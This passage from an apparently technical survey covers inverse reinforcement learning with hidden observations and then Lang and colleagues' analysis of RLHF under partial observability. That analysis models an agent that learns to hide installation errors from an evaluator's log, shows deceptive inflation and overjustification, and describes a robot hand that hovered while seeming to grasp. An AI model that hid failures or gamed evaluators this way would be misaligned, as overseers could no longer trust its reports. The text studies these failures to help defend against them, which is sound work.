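3. Raise the weight of every feature that occurs more often than predicted, and lower the weight of every feature that occurs less often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions match the observations.

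Step 2 needs a rule that turns weights into behaviour. Many distributions over trajectories have the right feature expectations, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ Pr(X) log Pr(X), which is the most evenly spread. The result is

$$\Pr(X) = \frac{1}{\Xi(\theta)}\exp\Big(\sum_k \theta_k \sum_{(s,a)\in X}\phi_k(s,a)\Big),$$

where X is a trajectory and Ξ(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory's probability therefore grows exponentially with its return. (If moves can fail, the chance of each failure multiplies in as well.)

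Suppose the hallway forks beyond the door into a short arm and a long arm. On each round the patroller drives into one arm, turns around at the end and comes back. The only feature is "turns around in the long arm". A learner that sees the whole hallway observes this in 75% of rounds, so the feature expectation is 0.75. The formula gives the long arm a probability of e^θ/(1+e^θ), which equals 0.75 when θ = ln 3, or about 1.1.

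The function σ also described an evaluator's comparisons, and the size of the weight θ again depends on the assumed form of the inconsistency. If the patroller always took the long arm, θ would grow without limit.

### Counting only what is visible

When both arms are out of sight, two candidate rewards are identical on every visible cell, but one favours turning around in the long arm and the other in the short arm.

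Bogert and Doshi's 2014 method restricts the observed and predicted feature counts to visible cells. In the forked hallway, both counts are zero whatever the weight, so step 3 never changes it. In the actual patrol, the visible features should still carry some indirect information about the hidden part of the route. A patroller with further to go spends less time near the door, which affects how many moves the learner sees. The usual gradient methods can fail to learn weights for features that occur only in hidden cells, so Bogert and Doshi used Nelder–Mead, a search that tries different weights without needing a gradient.

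They ran 200 simulations per setting in a small building and 400 in a larger one, and the success rate never exceeded 60%. After nearly six minutes of watching, the learner did as well as one that knew the patrollers' policies from the start, so the remaining failures were due to the difficulty of the task itself. With real robots, the learner saw about 10% of the cells. Its success rate rose with watching time to about 60%, which was not significantly different from the rate in simulation.

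One version of the method predicted the patrollers less accurately as more of the hallway came into view, and with a full view it did no better than with 10% of it visible. Its model left out what happened when the patrollers met in the narrow hallway, where one might stop while the other sidestepped it. Bogert and Doshi's preferred version treated each of these encounters as a small game. If an encounter was out of sight, the learner considered several ways the robots might have passed each other and gave more weight to those that fitted the visible traffic.

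### Averaging over the hidden stretches

The same idea works for whole hidden stretches. In 2016, Bogert, Lin and colleagues, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, replaced the missing counts with expected ones. Let Y be the visible part of a trajectory, Z a possible hidden part, and N the number of trajectories. The feature expectation becomes

$$\hat\phi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{Y}\sum_{Z}\Pr(Z\mid Y;\theta)\sum_{(s,a)\in Y\cup Z}\phi_k(s,a).$$

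The probability of each hidden part depends on the weights, which the learner must estimate. It therefore uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current weights to compute the expected counts, and the M-step refits the weights to those counts by the ordinary maximum-entropy method.

In the forked hallway, the learner has to infer which arm the patroller took from how long it stays away. If moves never failed, the long arm would always take longer, and the learner could tell from a single round which arm the patroller had used. Suppose instead that moves sometimes fail, so that absences are long in 90% of long-arm rounds and 20% of short-arm rounds. The patroller still takes the long arm 75% of the time, so the learner sees long absences in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 72.5% of rounds. The learner starts from θ = 0, which gives each arm a probability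 of 0.5.

- **E-step:** After a long absence, the probability that the patroller used the long arm is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. After a short one it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40) = 0.11. The expected count is 0.725 × 0.82 + 0.275 × 0.11 = 0.62.
- **M-step:** A feature expectation of 0.62 requires a weight of about 0.5.

The next two rounds give estimates of 0.69 and 0.72, which approach the true value of 0.75, so the learner has recovered a preference about places it did not observe.

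If the arms are equally long, absences are long in 90% of rounds whichever arm the patroller uses, so the length of an absence carries no information about the arm. However long the learner watches, the probability it gives the left arm stays at its starting value, whether that is 0.5 or 0.9. Every weight fits the observations equally well. The equal-pay argument has the same basis.

EM still returns an answer. Bogert and colleagues restart it from several random weights because it can get stuck at a poor solution, then keep the result with the highest entropy. Here that is whichever start was closest to 0.5. This may be a reasonable default, but a learner whose goal lies in the left arm should not treat it as evidence.

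They also used the method to learn from people. Volunteers sorted 24 balls into two bins while a motion-capture system and a video camera recorded them. Some of the balls were soft clay, which needed a gentle grip, but no sensor measured force. Gentle grabs take longer on average, so the timing was a clue, like the length of the patroller's absence. Without such a clue, the learned reward would have given a robot no reason to be gentle. A robot arm learned from these recordings to sort the balls and handle the soft ones gently.

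### Inference against the clock

The number of possible hidden stretches grows exponentially with their length. With four actions per step, 20 hidden steps allow 4²⁰ action sequences, about a trillion, and a second hidden robot multiplies that by another trillion. *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* (Bogert and Doshi, 2017) therefore samples hidden stretches instead of listing them all. Its method, Gibbs sampling, fills the gap at random and then repeatedly redraws small pieces of it to fit the pieces around them.

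In tests on the patrol, each run had a 25-minute limit. The learner watched for at most 6 minutes and spent another 8 to 10 calculating. When little of the hallway was visible, redrawing one robot's state and action together gave the most accurate predictions. This version succeeded at least as often as counting only what was visible. Redrawing larger pieces took so long that many runs timed out.

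Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saved more time by updating the previous weights after each new trajectory instead of refitting to all the data. In their simulations, refitting never succeeded in more than 40% of runs. It timed out in over half of runs when little was visible and in about 10% with a full view. The incremental method eventually reached similar accuracy up to four times as fast, and it succeeded in about 65% of runs with a full view. Success rates on the patrol therefore partly depend on computing speed, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the learner misjudged the patrollers. *I2RL* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) also reports an advantage for the incremental method in experiments that included physical robots.

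### Adding sound

Another sensor might distinguish two equally long arms, which faster computation cannot do. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, Shahryari and Doshi (2017) gave the learner a microphone. Sound intensity falls with the square of distance, so the sound from a patroller four metres away is four times as intense as from one eight metres away. A change in intensity also suggests whether the patroller is approaching or leaving. For a robot moving in a straight line at constant speed, the intensity at time t has the form k/(at² + bt + c), and the learner fits this curve to its readings within each time step.

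The E-step then weights each possible trajectory T by how well it explains the observations o₁, o₂, and so on:

$$\Pr(T\mid o) \propto \Pr(T;\theta)\prod_i \Pr(o_i\mid s_i,a_i).$$

The last factor is the observation model, which describes how likely each reading is in each situation. The learner has to know it in advance. In the forked hallway, the microphone helps only if, from where the learner is listening, the robot sounds different in each arm.

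A simpler method picks the most likely state and action for each reading separately and treats the result as the true trajectory. It ignores how the robot could have moved from one place to the next. With real robots and a limit of 30 minutes, the full method succeeded in 7 of 10 runs and the simpler one in 4. A learner that set off at a random time succeeded once.

With only ten runs per method, a gap at least as large as 7 against 4 would occur by chance about 37% of the time if the full and simpler methods were equally good (by Fisher's exact test). For 7 against 1, the figure is about 2%. The main evidence for the full method over the simpler one therefore comes from the simulations, in which it did better as noise increased.

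### Sorting onions

Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, handled gaps and sensor noise in one calculation. They look for the weights that are most probable given the visible data:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \Pr(\theta)\prod_Y\sum_Z \Pr(Y,Z\mid\theta).$$

MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, and "marginal" refers to the sum over hidden stretches Z. Another sum covers the true states and actions that could have produced each noisy reading. The program improves the weights directly by gradient ascent. It shortens the sum by searching forward from the last visible step before a gap and backward from the first visible step after it.

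Bogert and colleagues had shown that, under their assumptions, EM also maximises the probability of the visible data. Marginal MAP adds the prior Pr(θ), a guess about the weights made before any observation, to this objective, but it uses no further evidence about what happened out of sight. With two equally long arms, the sum is the same for every weight, so the prior alone determines the answer.

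Marginal MAP still did better in the tests. In the first, a simulated drone watched a fugitive cross a four-by-four grid with forest cover, and the researchers hid between 10% and 40% of the fugitive's movements. They measured error as how much worse the learned policy was than the fugitive's own under the true reward. Marginal MAP had much lower error than a version of EM they extended to handle noise, especially when the drone's sensor was wrong 30% of the time about whether the fugitive had reached its goal.

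The second test used a person sorting onions on a conveyor. The researchers made 12 recordings, in which passers-by hid four steps on average. They estimated that the recognition software was wrong about 30% of the time. Each method learned a policy from the recordings, and a robot arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each policy:

| | Marginal MAP | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions in the bin | 23 | 16 |
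| Good onions in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left on the conveyor | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left on the conveyor | 7 | 9 |
| Share of binned onions that were blemished | 92% | 62% |
| Share of blemished onions that it binned | 77% | 64% |

Marginal MAP also learned more than ten times as fast here. But the counts add up to 30 blemished onions in one trial and 25 in the other, so the mix differed between trials. The arm relied on its own camera while sorting, so some errors may come from misreading onions rather than from badly learned preferences.

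*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) addresses readings that come from the wrong object. In a simulated warehouse, a new robot learned by watching another robot sort onions while a person walked past in a shirt the same blue as the sorting robot's gripper. The learner estimated how likely each reading was to have come from the sorting robot. A mirror behind that robot showed the learner some of what it could not see directly, and the learner worked out from the demonstrations what the reflections meant.

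When the learner started with plausible guesses about where readings came from, its error was very low after four or more demonstrations. The other methods that worked from raw readings did not improve with more data. All of these runs included the mirror, so its contribution is unclear. Even a learner given the true trajectories needed two demonstrations, because it had to see the robot handle both a good onion and a blemished one.

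Up to 2022, this work depended heavily on information given to the learner in advance. Researchers chose the features by hand and worked with small grids or short sorting tasks. Most methods also had to be given the rate at which the demonstrator's moves failed, although Bogert and Doshi's *Toward Estimating Others' Transition Models Under Occlusion for Multi-Robot IRL* (2015) dropped this requirement for patrolling robots. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) extended the maximum-entropy method to noisy observations in general and again used EM to find the weights.

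### When the demonstrator sees only part of the world

The patrollers and the onion sorters knew their own situation, and only the learner's view was partial. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, studied a demonstrator that acts in a POMDP and so has to guess the state too. It holds a belief b, which gives each state a probability. After taking action a and observing z, it updates the belief to

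$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,z)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(z\mid b,a)},$$

where T is the probability that a leads from s to s′, O is the probability of observing z on arriving in s′, and the denominator makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The demonstrator's policy chooses actions according to this belief.

Suppose a patroller's charging dock is equally likely to be in either arm of a fork. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 10, and a wrong turn earns nothing. At the fork, the patroller can stop and take a sensor reading, which reduces its reward by 1 and is right 80% of the time. Its expected reward is 5 without a reading and 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 with one, so it stops at the fork every time and still drives into the empty arm in one run out of five.

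An observer who can see the dock and assumes the patroller can too would conclude that the patroller likes stopping at forks and sometimes prefers empty arms. A robot trained on the reward she inferred would stop at forks even with a perfect map. Modelling the patroller's belief explains both habits without assuming any strange preference.

Choi and Kim had spoken dialogue systems in mind as a practical use. When such a system may have misheard a caller, it can ask another question, and its reward has to balance the burden of asking against the risk of getting the request wrong. Designers usually adjusted these rewards by hand until the system behaved well. Inferring the reward from a good demonstrator would replace this trial and error.

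Behaviour alone may not reveal whether the demonstrator is mistaken or has unusual preferences. A patroller that wants the dock and wrongly believes it is on the left takes the same turn as one that knows the dock is on the right but prefers the empty arm. Choi and Kim avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows everything about the POMDP, including the sensor's error rate and the initial belief, except the reward. When the observer works from trajectories, she also has the demonstrator's own observations.

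Even then, infinitely many rewards fit, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The classic method that Choi and Kim build on therefore looks for a reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. *Task-guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe, Lennon and colleagues, 2021) also presents an algorithm for POMDPs, designed for cases where the demonstrator and the learner have different information.

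An observer who does not know what the patroller saw can still learn about its aims by changing the situation. If she puts the dock in plain sight and the patroller drives straight to it every time, a preference for empty arms no longer explains its earlier wrong turns.

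## An installation log that hides errors from the evaluator

An agent trained on an evaluator's judgements adapts to her beliefs, including the mistaken ones, whereas the patrolling robots behaved the same way whatever the learner concluded about them. Lang and colleagues study this with a small model of an agent that installs software. The evaluator compares runs by reading the log, the text that the agent's commands print. The agent can run an installer in a way that discards error messages.

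### Silence in the log

The agent has to set up a computer's Nvidia graphics card. It installs the drivers, which always works, and can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p. A successful attempt prints a confirmation, and a failed one prints an error unless the agent has added `2> /dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages.

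| What happens after the drivers | True return | What the log then shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | 1 | nothing |
| CUDA installs | 11 | a confirmation |
| CUDA fails, error shown | −4 | an error |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −4 − r | nothing |

The number r is how much worse the evaluator considers a hidden failure than an open one. The agent can also stop before installing the drivers, or try CUDA without them, which always fails. There are eight possible runs in total, counting successes with and without the trick separately, but they produce only five different logs.

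If the log shows nothing after the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Let p_H, her suspicion, be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. She then values the silent log at

$$(1-p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H\,(-4-r) = 1 - p_H(5+r).$$

In general, her belief B(τ′ | o) is the probability she gives to run τ′ after reading log o. It can be any probability distribution, accurate or not. The observed return of a run τ is the return she expects after reading its log:

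$$G_{obs}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))\,G(\tau').$$

When she compares two logs, her preference follows the same σ formula as before, with observed returns in place of true ones. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that she saw everything. It runs the formula backwards, as with the delivery robot, and recovers G_obs up to a constant where it should have recovered G. The agent then learns to maximise J_obs instead of J:

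$$J_{obs}(\pi) = \sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau)\,G_{obs}(\tau), \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau).$$

Lang and colleagues reorder the first sum to make the difference clearer. J weights the return of each run by how often the run happens, while J_obs weights it by the average probability the evaluator assigns to it. Training on J_obs therefore favours policies that make her believe a good run happened. In terms of the equal-pay argument, G_obs is one of the many rewards ρ that an overseer could attach to the recordings, and the evaluator's beliefs determine which one.

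### How suspicious she has to be

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and r is 1. The average returns are:

| Policy after the drivers | True | Observed, p_H = 0.5 | Observed, p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

With a suspicion of 0.5, training selects the policy that hides errors. With a suspicion of 0.9, it selects the right one. To find where the agent switches, note that both ways of trying CUDA earn 11 on success, so only failures separate them. An open failure earns −4 and a hidden one appears to earn 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding therefore wins whenever

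$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

If r, which measures how much the evaluator minds concealment, is 1, the threshold is 83%. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure still trains the agent to hide failures, because a visible error would make her certain of the failure. If r is 20, a suspicion above 20% is enough to prevent this. The threshold doesn't depend on the installation's chance of success.

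If CUDA installs less than a third of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, but the agent won't learn it at any level of suspicion on the evaluator's part. When the probability of a successful install is p = 0.1, stopping is worth 1, an open attempt −2.5 and a hidden one −3.4. At a suspicion of 0.5, hiding looks best to the evaluator, with an observed return of −0.7. At 0.9, the open attempt looks best and stopping looks worst, at −4.4, because every run that stops leaves a log that shows nothing about CUDA, which she distrusts. An agent that hides its failures leaves such a log in only 90% of runs, and the other 10% end in a visible success, so hiding looks better than stopping whatever she believes.

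### Two ways to look better

Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistake about a run into two errors, at most one of which is above zero:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\ G_{obs}(\tau)-G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\ G(\tau)-G_{obs}(\tau)).$$

The first is the overestimation error and the second is the underestimation error. A bar over either denotes its average over the runs a policy produces.

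They then compare a policy with a reference policy, for which they use the best policy under the true return.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower J.

At p = 0.5 and a suspicion of 0.5, the agent that hides errors shows deceptive inflation. A hidden failure is worth −5 but looks like −2 to the evaluator. This happens in half the runs, so the evaluator overestimates the agent's return by 1.5 on average. It doesn't overestimate the return of an agent that shows its errors. At p = 0.1 and a suspicion of 0.9, the trained agent shows overjustification. If the agent stopped, the evaluator would underestimate its return by 5.4. The trained agent avoids this by openly attempting an installation that will probably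 fail, which lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

The main theorem assumes that each run produces one definite log. Let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs but not J, and let π* be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

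The proof takes a few lines. For any single run, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G. Averaging over the runs of a policy gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{obs}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Since π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J, the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must be larger too, so π_obs either raises the overestimation error or lowers the underestimation error. The higher J_obs and the lower J supply the remaining condition in each definition. (This is why the theorem excludes a π* that also maximises J_obs. The two policies would then tie on J_obs, and deceptive inflation requires a strict increase.)

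The theorem is close to an accounting identity, so its conclusion is hard to avoid but of little use for predicting the amount of harm. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates it as a bound on the error: the extra error in the evaluation must be at least as large as the loss of true return. In the table above, the error rises by 1.5, of which 0.5 offsets the lost return and 1 is the gain in apparent return.

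Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts a language model directly to favour the answers people preferred. Lang and colleagues argue that DPO has the same problem. They rely on a theorem by Hejna and Sadigh, which shows that a more general method converges to a policy that maximises the implicit reward that best matches the judgements. If the evaluator judged logs, that implicit reward is again G_obs.

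### A log that nobody wants to read

In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The NumPy installer prints an error if it fails and nothing if it succeeds, so no output can also be a sign of success. With `--verbose`, it also prints a long report when it succeeds, which the evaluator would rather not see.

Count returns from the point where Python is installed. A working NumPy is worth 5, or 5 − r if it comes with the long report, and a failed attempt is worth −1. When the log shows nothing after Python, the evaluator believes with probability p_D, her trust, that the agent installed NumPy quietly, and otherwise that it stopped. Silence therefore looks worth 5p_D. With p = 0.5 and r = 1:

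| Policy after Python | True | Observed, p_D = 0.9 | Observed, p_D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with the long report | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator teaches the agent to do nothing and take the credit, while a distrustful one gets the long report. The long report earns p(5 − r) − (1 − p) = p(6 − r) − 1, so the agent stops after Python if

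$$p_D > \frac{p(6-r)-1}{5},$$

which is 0.3 here. The quiet installation is truly the best policy, but it never wins. Stopping leaves the same silence as a quiet success, without the risk of an error message.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan asked Emmons, one of the paper's authors, how much an overseer should worry about overjustification, since it leaves her well informed. Emmons described it as a tax on overseers' caution rather than a new danger. He also saw it as a hopeful sign, because the training that rewards hiding failures also rewards revealing good work. Filan compared it to costly signalling in economics. Emmons pointed out that here the human bears the cost, since the agent's reward goes up.

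In this tiny model, an overseer who wrote her own reward for each log could make the quiet installation the unique best policy. She would give a reward of 1 for an error message after Python, 0 for silence, and a penalty for long reports. Nobody should use such a reward, because an agent that could cause errors would do so. But the log does contain enough information to enforce the quiet installation, even though training on the evaluator's sincere comparisons cannot reach it.

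In other cases no feedback would help. Lang and colleagues describe three actions, two of which lead to states that look the same. The best action usually leads to one of these states but occasionally to a third that looks different. Its distribution of observations therefore lies between those of the other two actions, so no preference between observations would rank it first.

### What the simulations found

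To check the two thresholds, Lang and colleagues fitted a reward model, a list with one number per state, to a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities for pairs of runs. They then computed the best policy under the fitted rewards. They kept p at 0.5 and varied the penalty r and the evaluator's belief.

In the CUDA example, the agent switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the simulations agreed with the formula except in four settings, where the agent chose the long report although it should have stopped after Python.

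The form of the reward model may explain the exceptions. The theory allows training to fit any return function, but the simulated model had to add up one reward per state. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that such a sum may be unable to represent G_obs, but set the problem aside for convenience. In the NumPy example, the sum cannot represent it. A failed attempt after Python looks 1 + 5p_D worse than stopping there, because stopping looks so good, while a failed attempt without Python looks only 1 worse than stopping without Python. A single reward for the failed state cannot fit both differences, and a compromise makes the penalty for failing after Python too small. This favours attempting the installation, and all four exceptions are in that direction. In the CUDA example, the evaluator is equally suspicious of silence with and without drivers, so the two differences are equal and a sum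 of state rewards fits perfectly.

No people took part, so the simulations test the algebra and the fitting procedure. They provide no evidence about how suspicious real evaluators are.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

In both examples, the evaluator holds one fixed belief for each log, whichever policy produced it. Suppose instead that she knows which policy the agent follows and how often installations fail, and that she reasons perfectly. She then values each policy correctly. If she knows that the agent always stops after the drivers, she values silence at 1. If she knows that it tries CUDA and hides errors, she values silence at −5, because it always means a hidden failure. With p = 0.5, half of that policy's runs succeed and are worth 11, so she values the policy at 3 on average.

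Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for every policy under these conditions. The evaluator may still misjudge individual runs, but her errors cancel when averaged over the logs that a policy produces, because the average probability she gives to each run matches how often it happens. She could even value the policy correctly without seeing a log, by calculating its expected return. This is consistent with the equal-pay argument, because her rating now depends on the policy as well as on the log.

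This knowledge is hard to get in practice because real evaluators judge an agent while training is still changing it. Filan pointed out that the problem is also circular, since the agent learns to overjustify if the evaluator expects deception and to deceive if she expects honesty. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5 and r = 1, this circle has a stable point. If her suspicion is below 83%, the agent learns to hide failures. A log that is silent after the drivers then always means a hidden failure, so she should become more suspicious. Above 83%, the agent shows its errors, silent logs disappear, and nothing she sees contradicts her suspicion. Emmons said that the authors had considered choosing the belief strategically in this way but had not analysed how training would settle. At p = 0.1 the strategy fails because stopping loses at every level of suspicion.

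Good reasoning also can't replace a missing sensor. Emmons gave the example of a robot that washes dishes in a room without a camera. Even an evaluator with perfectly calibrated expectations about what happens there may be unable to give useful feedback on any particular run. The robot could carry out a clean porcelain plate as proof, at the risk of dropping it.

A designer who knows what the evaluator believes after seeing each log can sometimes infer the true return, even if those beliefs are wrong.

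### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem requires deterministic observations for only one step of its proof. If the same run can produce different logs, the preference rate for a pair of runs is an average over logs. Inverting the σ formula on that average does not give the average of the observed returns, so training may learn something other than G_obs. The identity that links the two errors to J_obs and J still holds. In the interview with Filan, Emmons guessed that the trade-off would appear in any process that selects what looks best to a human, though he wanted to check the mathematics. The paper's proof supports his guess, because its central lemma applies to any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, however they were found.

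A second restriction is that the log depends on the computer's states and not directly on the agent's actions. The model can still represent hidden errors, because it treats open and hidden failures as different states, but it leaves out what an agent may report about itself. Lang and colleagues mention a system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it isn't. Li and colleagues define observations over whole trajectories, including actions, and the inequality still holds in the same form. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, also allow observations to depend on actions.

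The evaluator is idealised. She assigns a probability to every possible run, averages their returns, and makes mistakes at rates that reveal exactly how much she prefers one log to another. This assumption about her mistakes is optimistic, and was also used for the delivery robot. Filan and Emmons agreed that it strengthens the claim that the failures exist. It gives less support to the thresholds, because a suspicion of 83% matters only if the evaluator really does weigh runs in this way.

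The paper concedes that nobody forms beliefs about entire sequences of computer states. Lang and Forré call the assumption unrealistic and replace it with beliefs about a run's features, such as whether a robot hand grasped the ball. Li and colleagues object that beliefs a designer has to specify by hand do not transfer to open-ended tasks. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model of the evaluator to correct the training. The theorem needs only the observed return, however the evaluator arrives at it.

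The model also assumes that the evaluator has unlimited time and skill and lacks only information. Real evaluators may see everything and still misjudge it. Emmons told Filan that this possibility partly motivated the paper, because a system that computes more than its evaluator in effect sees facts that she doesn't. The paper proves nothing about such cases, but its definitions are easy to apply to them. Lang and colleagues show that if every answer is either right or wrong and the evaluator is always certain, the average overestimation error is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the average underestimation error is the share that are right but rejected. Experiments with human judges can measure both.

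### Deception without intent

Lang and colleagues base deceptive inflation on Park and colleagues' earlier definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. The higher overestimation error corresponds to the false beliefs, and the higher J_obs corresponds to what the agent achieves through them. Neither condition refers to what the agent intends or whether it represents the evaluator's beliefs.

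Filan pointed out that, under this definition, whether a policy is deceptive can depend on how bad the evaluator is at forming true beliefs. Emmons gave the example of an evaluator who sees a robot open a refrigerator and somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He said that the definition deliberately leaves out the agent's inner workings so that it covers behaviour learned by trial and error, and he thought it most natural for policies that come out of training. A robot will learn to open the refrigerator if doing so earns better ratings, but there is no reason to expect this behaviour if the evaluator's mistake has no effect on training.

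Lang and colleagues add that the result is the same whether or not the AI wishes to cause a false belief. This is true for an evaluator reading one log, because an agent that found `2> /dev/null` by chance produces the same log as one that worked out what she would think. But the two agents might behave differently on a new task with a different log, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) likewise counts both deliberate strategies and accidental by-products of learning as deception.

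The names also fit some cases badly. In the NumPy example with a trust of 0.9, the agent that stops after Python has justified nothing, yet it shows overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, because it removes the small underestimation that a quiet installation would have caused. Overestimation is also not always harmful. In one of the paper's cases, the trained policy looks better than it is and is still the best available.

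Whether an agent counts as deceptive depends on the reference policy. If the truly best policy happens to keep the evaluator unusually well informed, an agent may count as deceptive merely for telling her less. When Filan raised this, Emmons said that he and his coauthors had considered letting users of the definition choose their own reference, but decided against it because the choice can change the meaning so much. For example, if the reference policy read the phone book aloud, an agent that didn't could count as deceptive because the evaluator would know fewer names.

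Emmons thought the theorem would probably fail with a different reference. By the lemma in the paper's appendix, the theorem still holds if the reference truly does better than the trained policy but looks worse. If the reference does no better, the theorem can fail, because a trained policy that improves on the reference can look better by being better.

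## A robot hand that only seemed to grasp, and how to correct for what the evaluator believed

In 2017 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray at OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. Evaluators judged it from videos. According to Lang and Forré, the evaluators sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour.

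Lang and Forré propose keeping the evaluator's feedback but interpreting it according to what she believed she saw. If she approved of a video because she believed it showed a grasp, her approval is evidence about grasping. Standard training treats it as evidence about hovering, which is what the hand actually did, so the correction is to credit the approval to grasping and then reward the hand for real grasps.

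The simulator records where the hand and the ball are. The evaluator never sees these positions, but the training program can read them, so it can base the reward on the full trajectory and separate a grasp from a hover. No reward computed from the video alone can do this, so if the program had only the video too, knowing the evaluator's beliefs would not make grasping enforceable. Lang and Forré assume access to the full trajectory throughout and concede that this may be unrealistic in very complex environments.

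### From ratings back to returns

Suppose a grasp has a return of 10, while hovering and staying away both have a return of 0. When the hand covers the ball in the video, the evaluator gives a probability of 0.8 to a grasp and 0.2 to a hover. When the hand stays away, she can tell. Her beliefs form a table of numbers, or matrix, with a row for each video and a column for each run (grasp, hover, away):

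$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Her value for a video is the sum of each number in its row times the return of the matching run. The first video is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to her, and the second is worth 0. The product B·G lists these values. We can recover the difference of 8 from her comparisons using the σ formula.

We can also run the calculation backwards. With the return of staying away fixed at 0, the unknown returns of grasping and hovering, g and h, must satisfy 0.8g + 0.2h = 8. The true returns, 10 and 0, fit this equation. So do 8 and 8, which standard training learns, and 0 and 40, which would make hovering the only thing worth doing. Raising g by any amount and lowering h by four times as much gives another solution, because the two changes cancel in the evaluator's average. The matrix therefore turns the list (1, −4, 0) into zeros. The lists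 that a matrix turns into zeros make up its *kernel*, and no number of comparisons can detect a change that lies in the kernel.

The feedback has a different gap when the evaluator is certain that she saw a grasp. Her first row is then (1, 0, 0), so her feedback fixes the return of grasping at 10 but does not constrain the return of hovering. Crediting her approval to the grasp shows that grasping is good, but other evidence is needed to show that hovering is not.

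The structure of the reward can help because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, a return is a sum of rewards for individual states, so not every list of returns is possible. A second matrix, Γ, turns a list of state rewards into the returns of all runs, and the lists of returns it can produce are its *image*.

Suppose each run lasts two seconds. The hand either grasps or hovers, for one second or for both, or it stays away. A second of grasping earns g, a second of hovering earns h, and a second away earns nothing. The evaluator is 50% sure that a short contact was a grasp and 90% sure that a long one was. If the true rewards are 5 and 0, she values the short contact at 2.5 and the long one at 9:

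$$0.5g + 0.5h = 2.5, \qquad 0.9\cdot 2g + 0.1\cdot 2h = 9.$$

Only g = 5 and h = 0 satisfy both equations. The overseer has learned that hovering is worthless, although the evaluator never saw a video that clearly showed it. This works because the evaluator's confidence differs between the two videos. If she were 80% sure of both, the second equation would be twice the first, and the values of g and h would again be ambiguous.

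Lang and colleagues prove the general result. A candidate return function G̃ leads to the same comparisons as the true G exactly when it changes her value for every video by the same constant c. Each row of B adds up to 1, so adding c to every return also adds c to every video's value. The matrix must therefore turn G̃ − G − c into zeros, which means that

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma.$$

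The *ambiguity* is the set of possible G′, the return functions that state rewards can produce and that the belief matrix maps to zero. If it contains only zero, comparisons determine the return up to a constant, as they do when the evaluator sees everything. Otherwise, adding a nonzero G′ to the return can change the best policy, for example from grasping to hovering, whereas potential shaping changes the rewards along the way but never the best policy.

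### Correcting the installation logs

Lang and colleagues repeated their simulations of the installation tasks with the evaluator's belief matrix built into the fitting procedure.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Best policy | Standard training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | suspicion 0.5 | try, show errors | try, hide errors | try, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | suspicion 0.9 | stop | try, show errors | stop |
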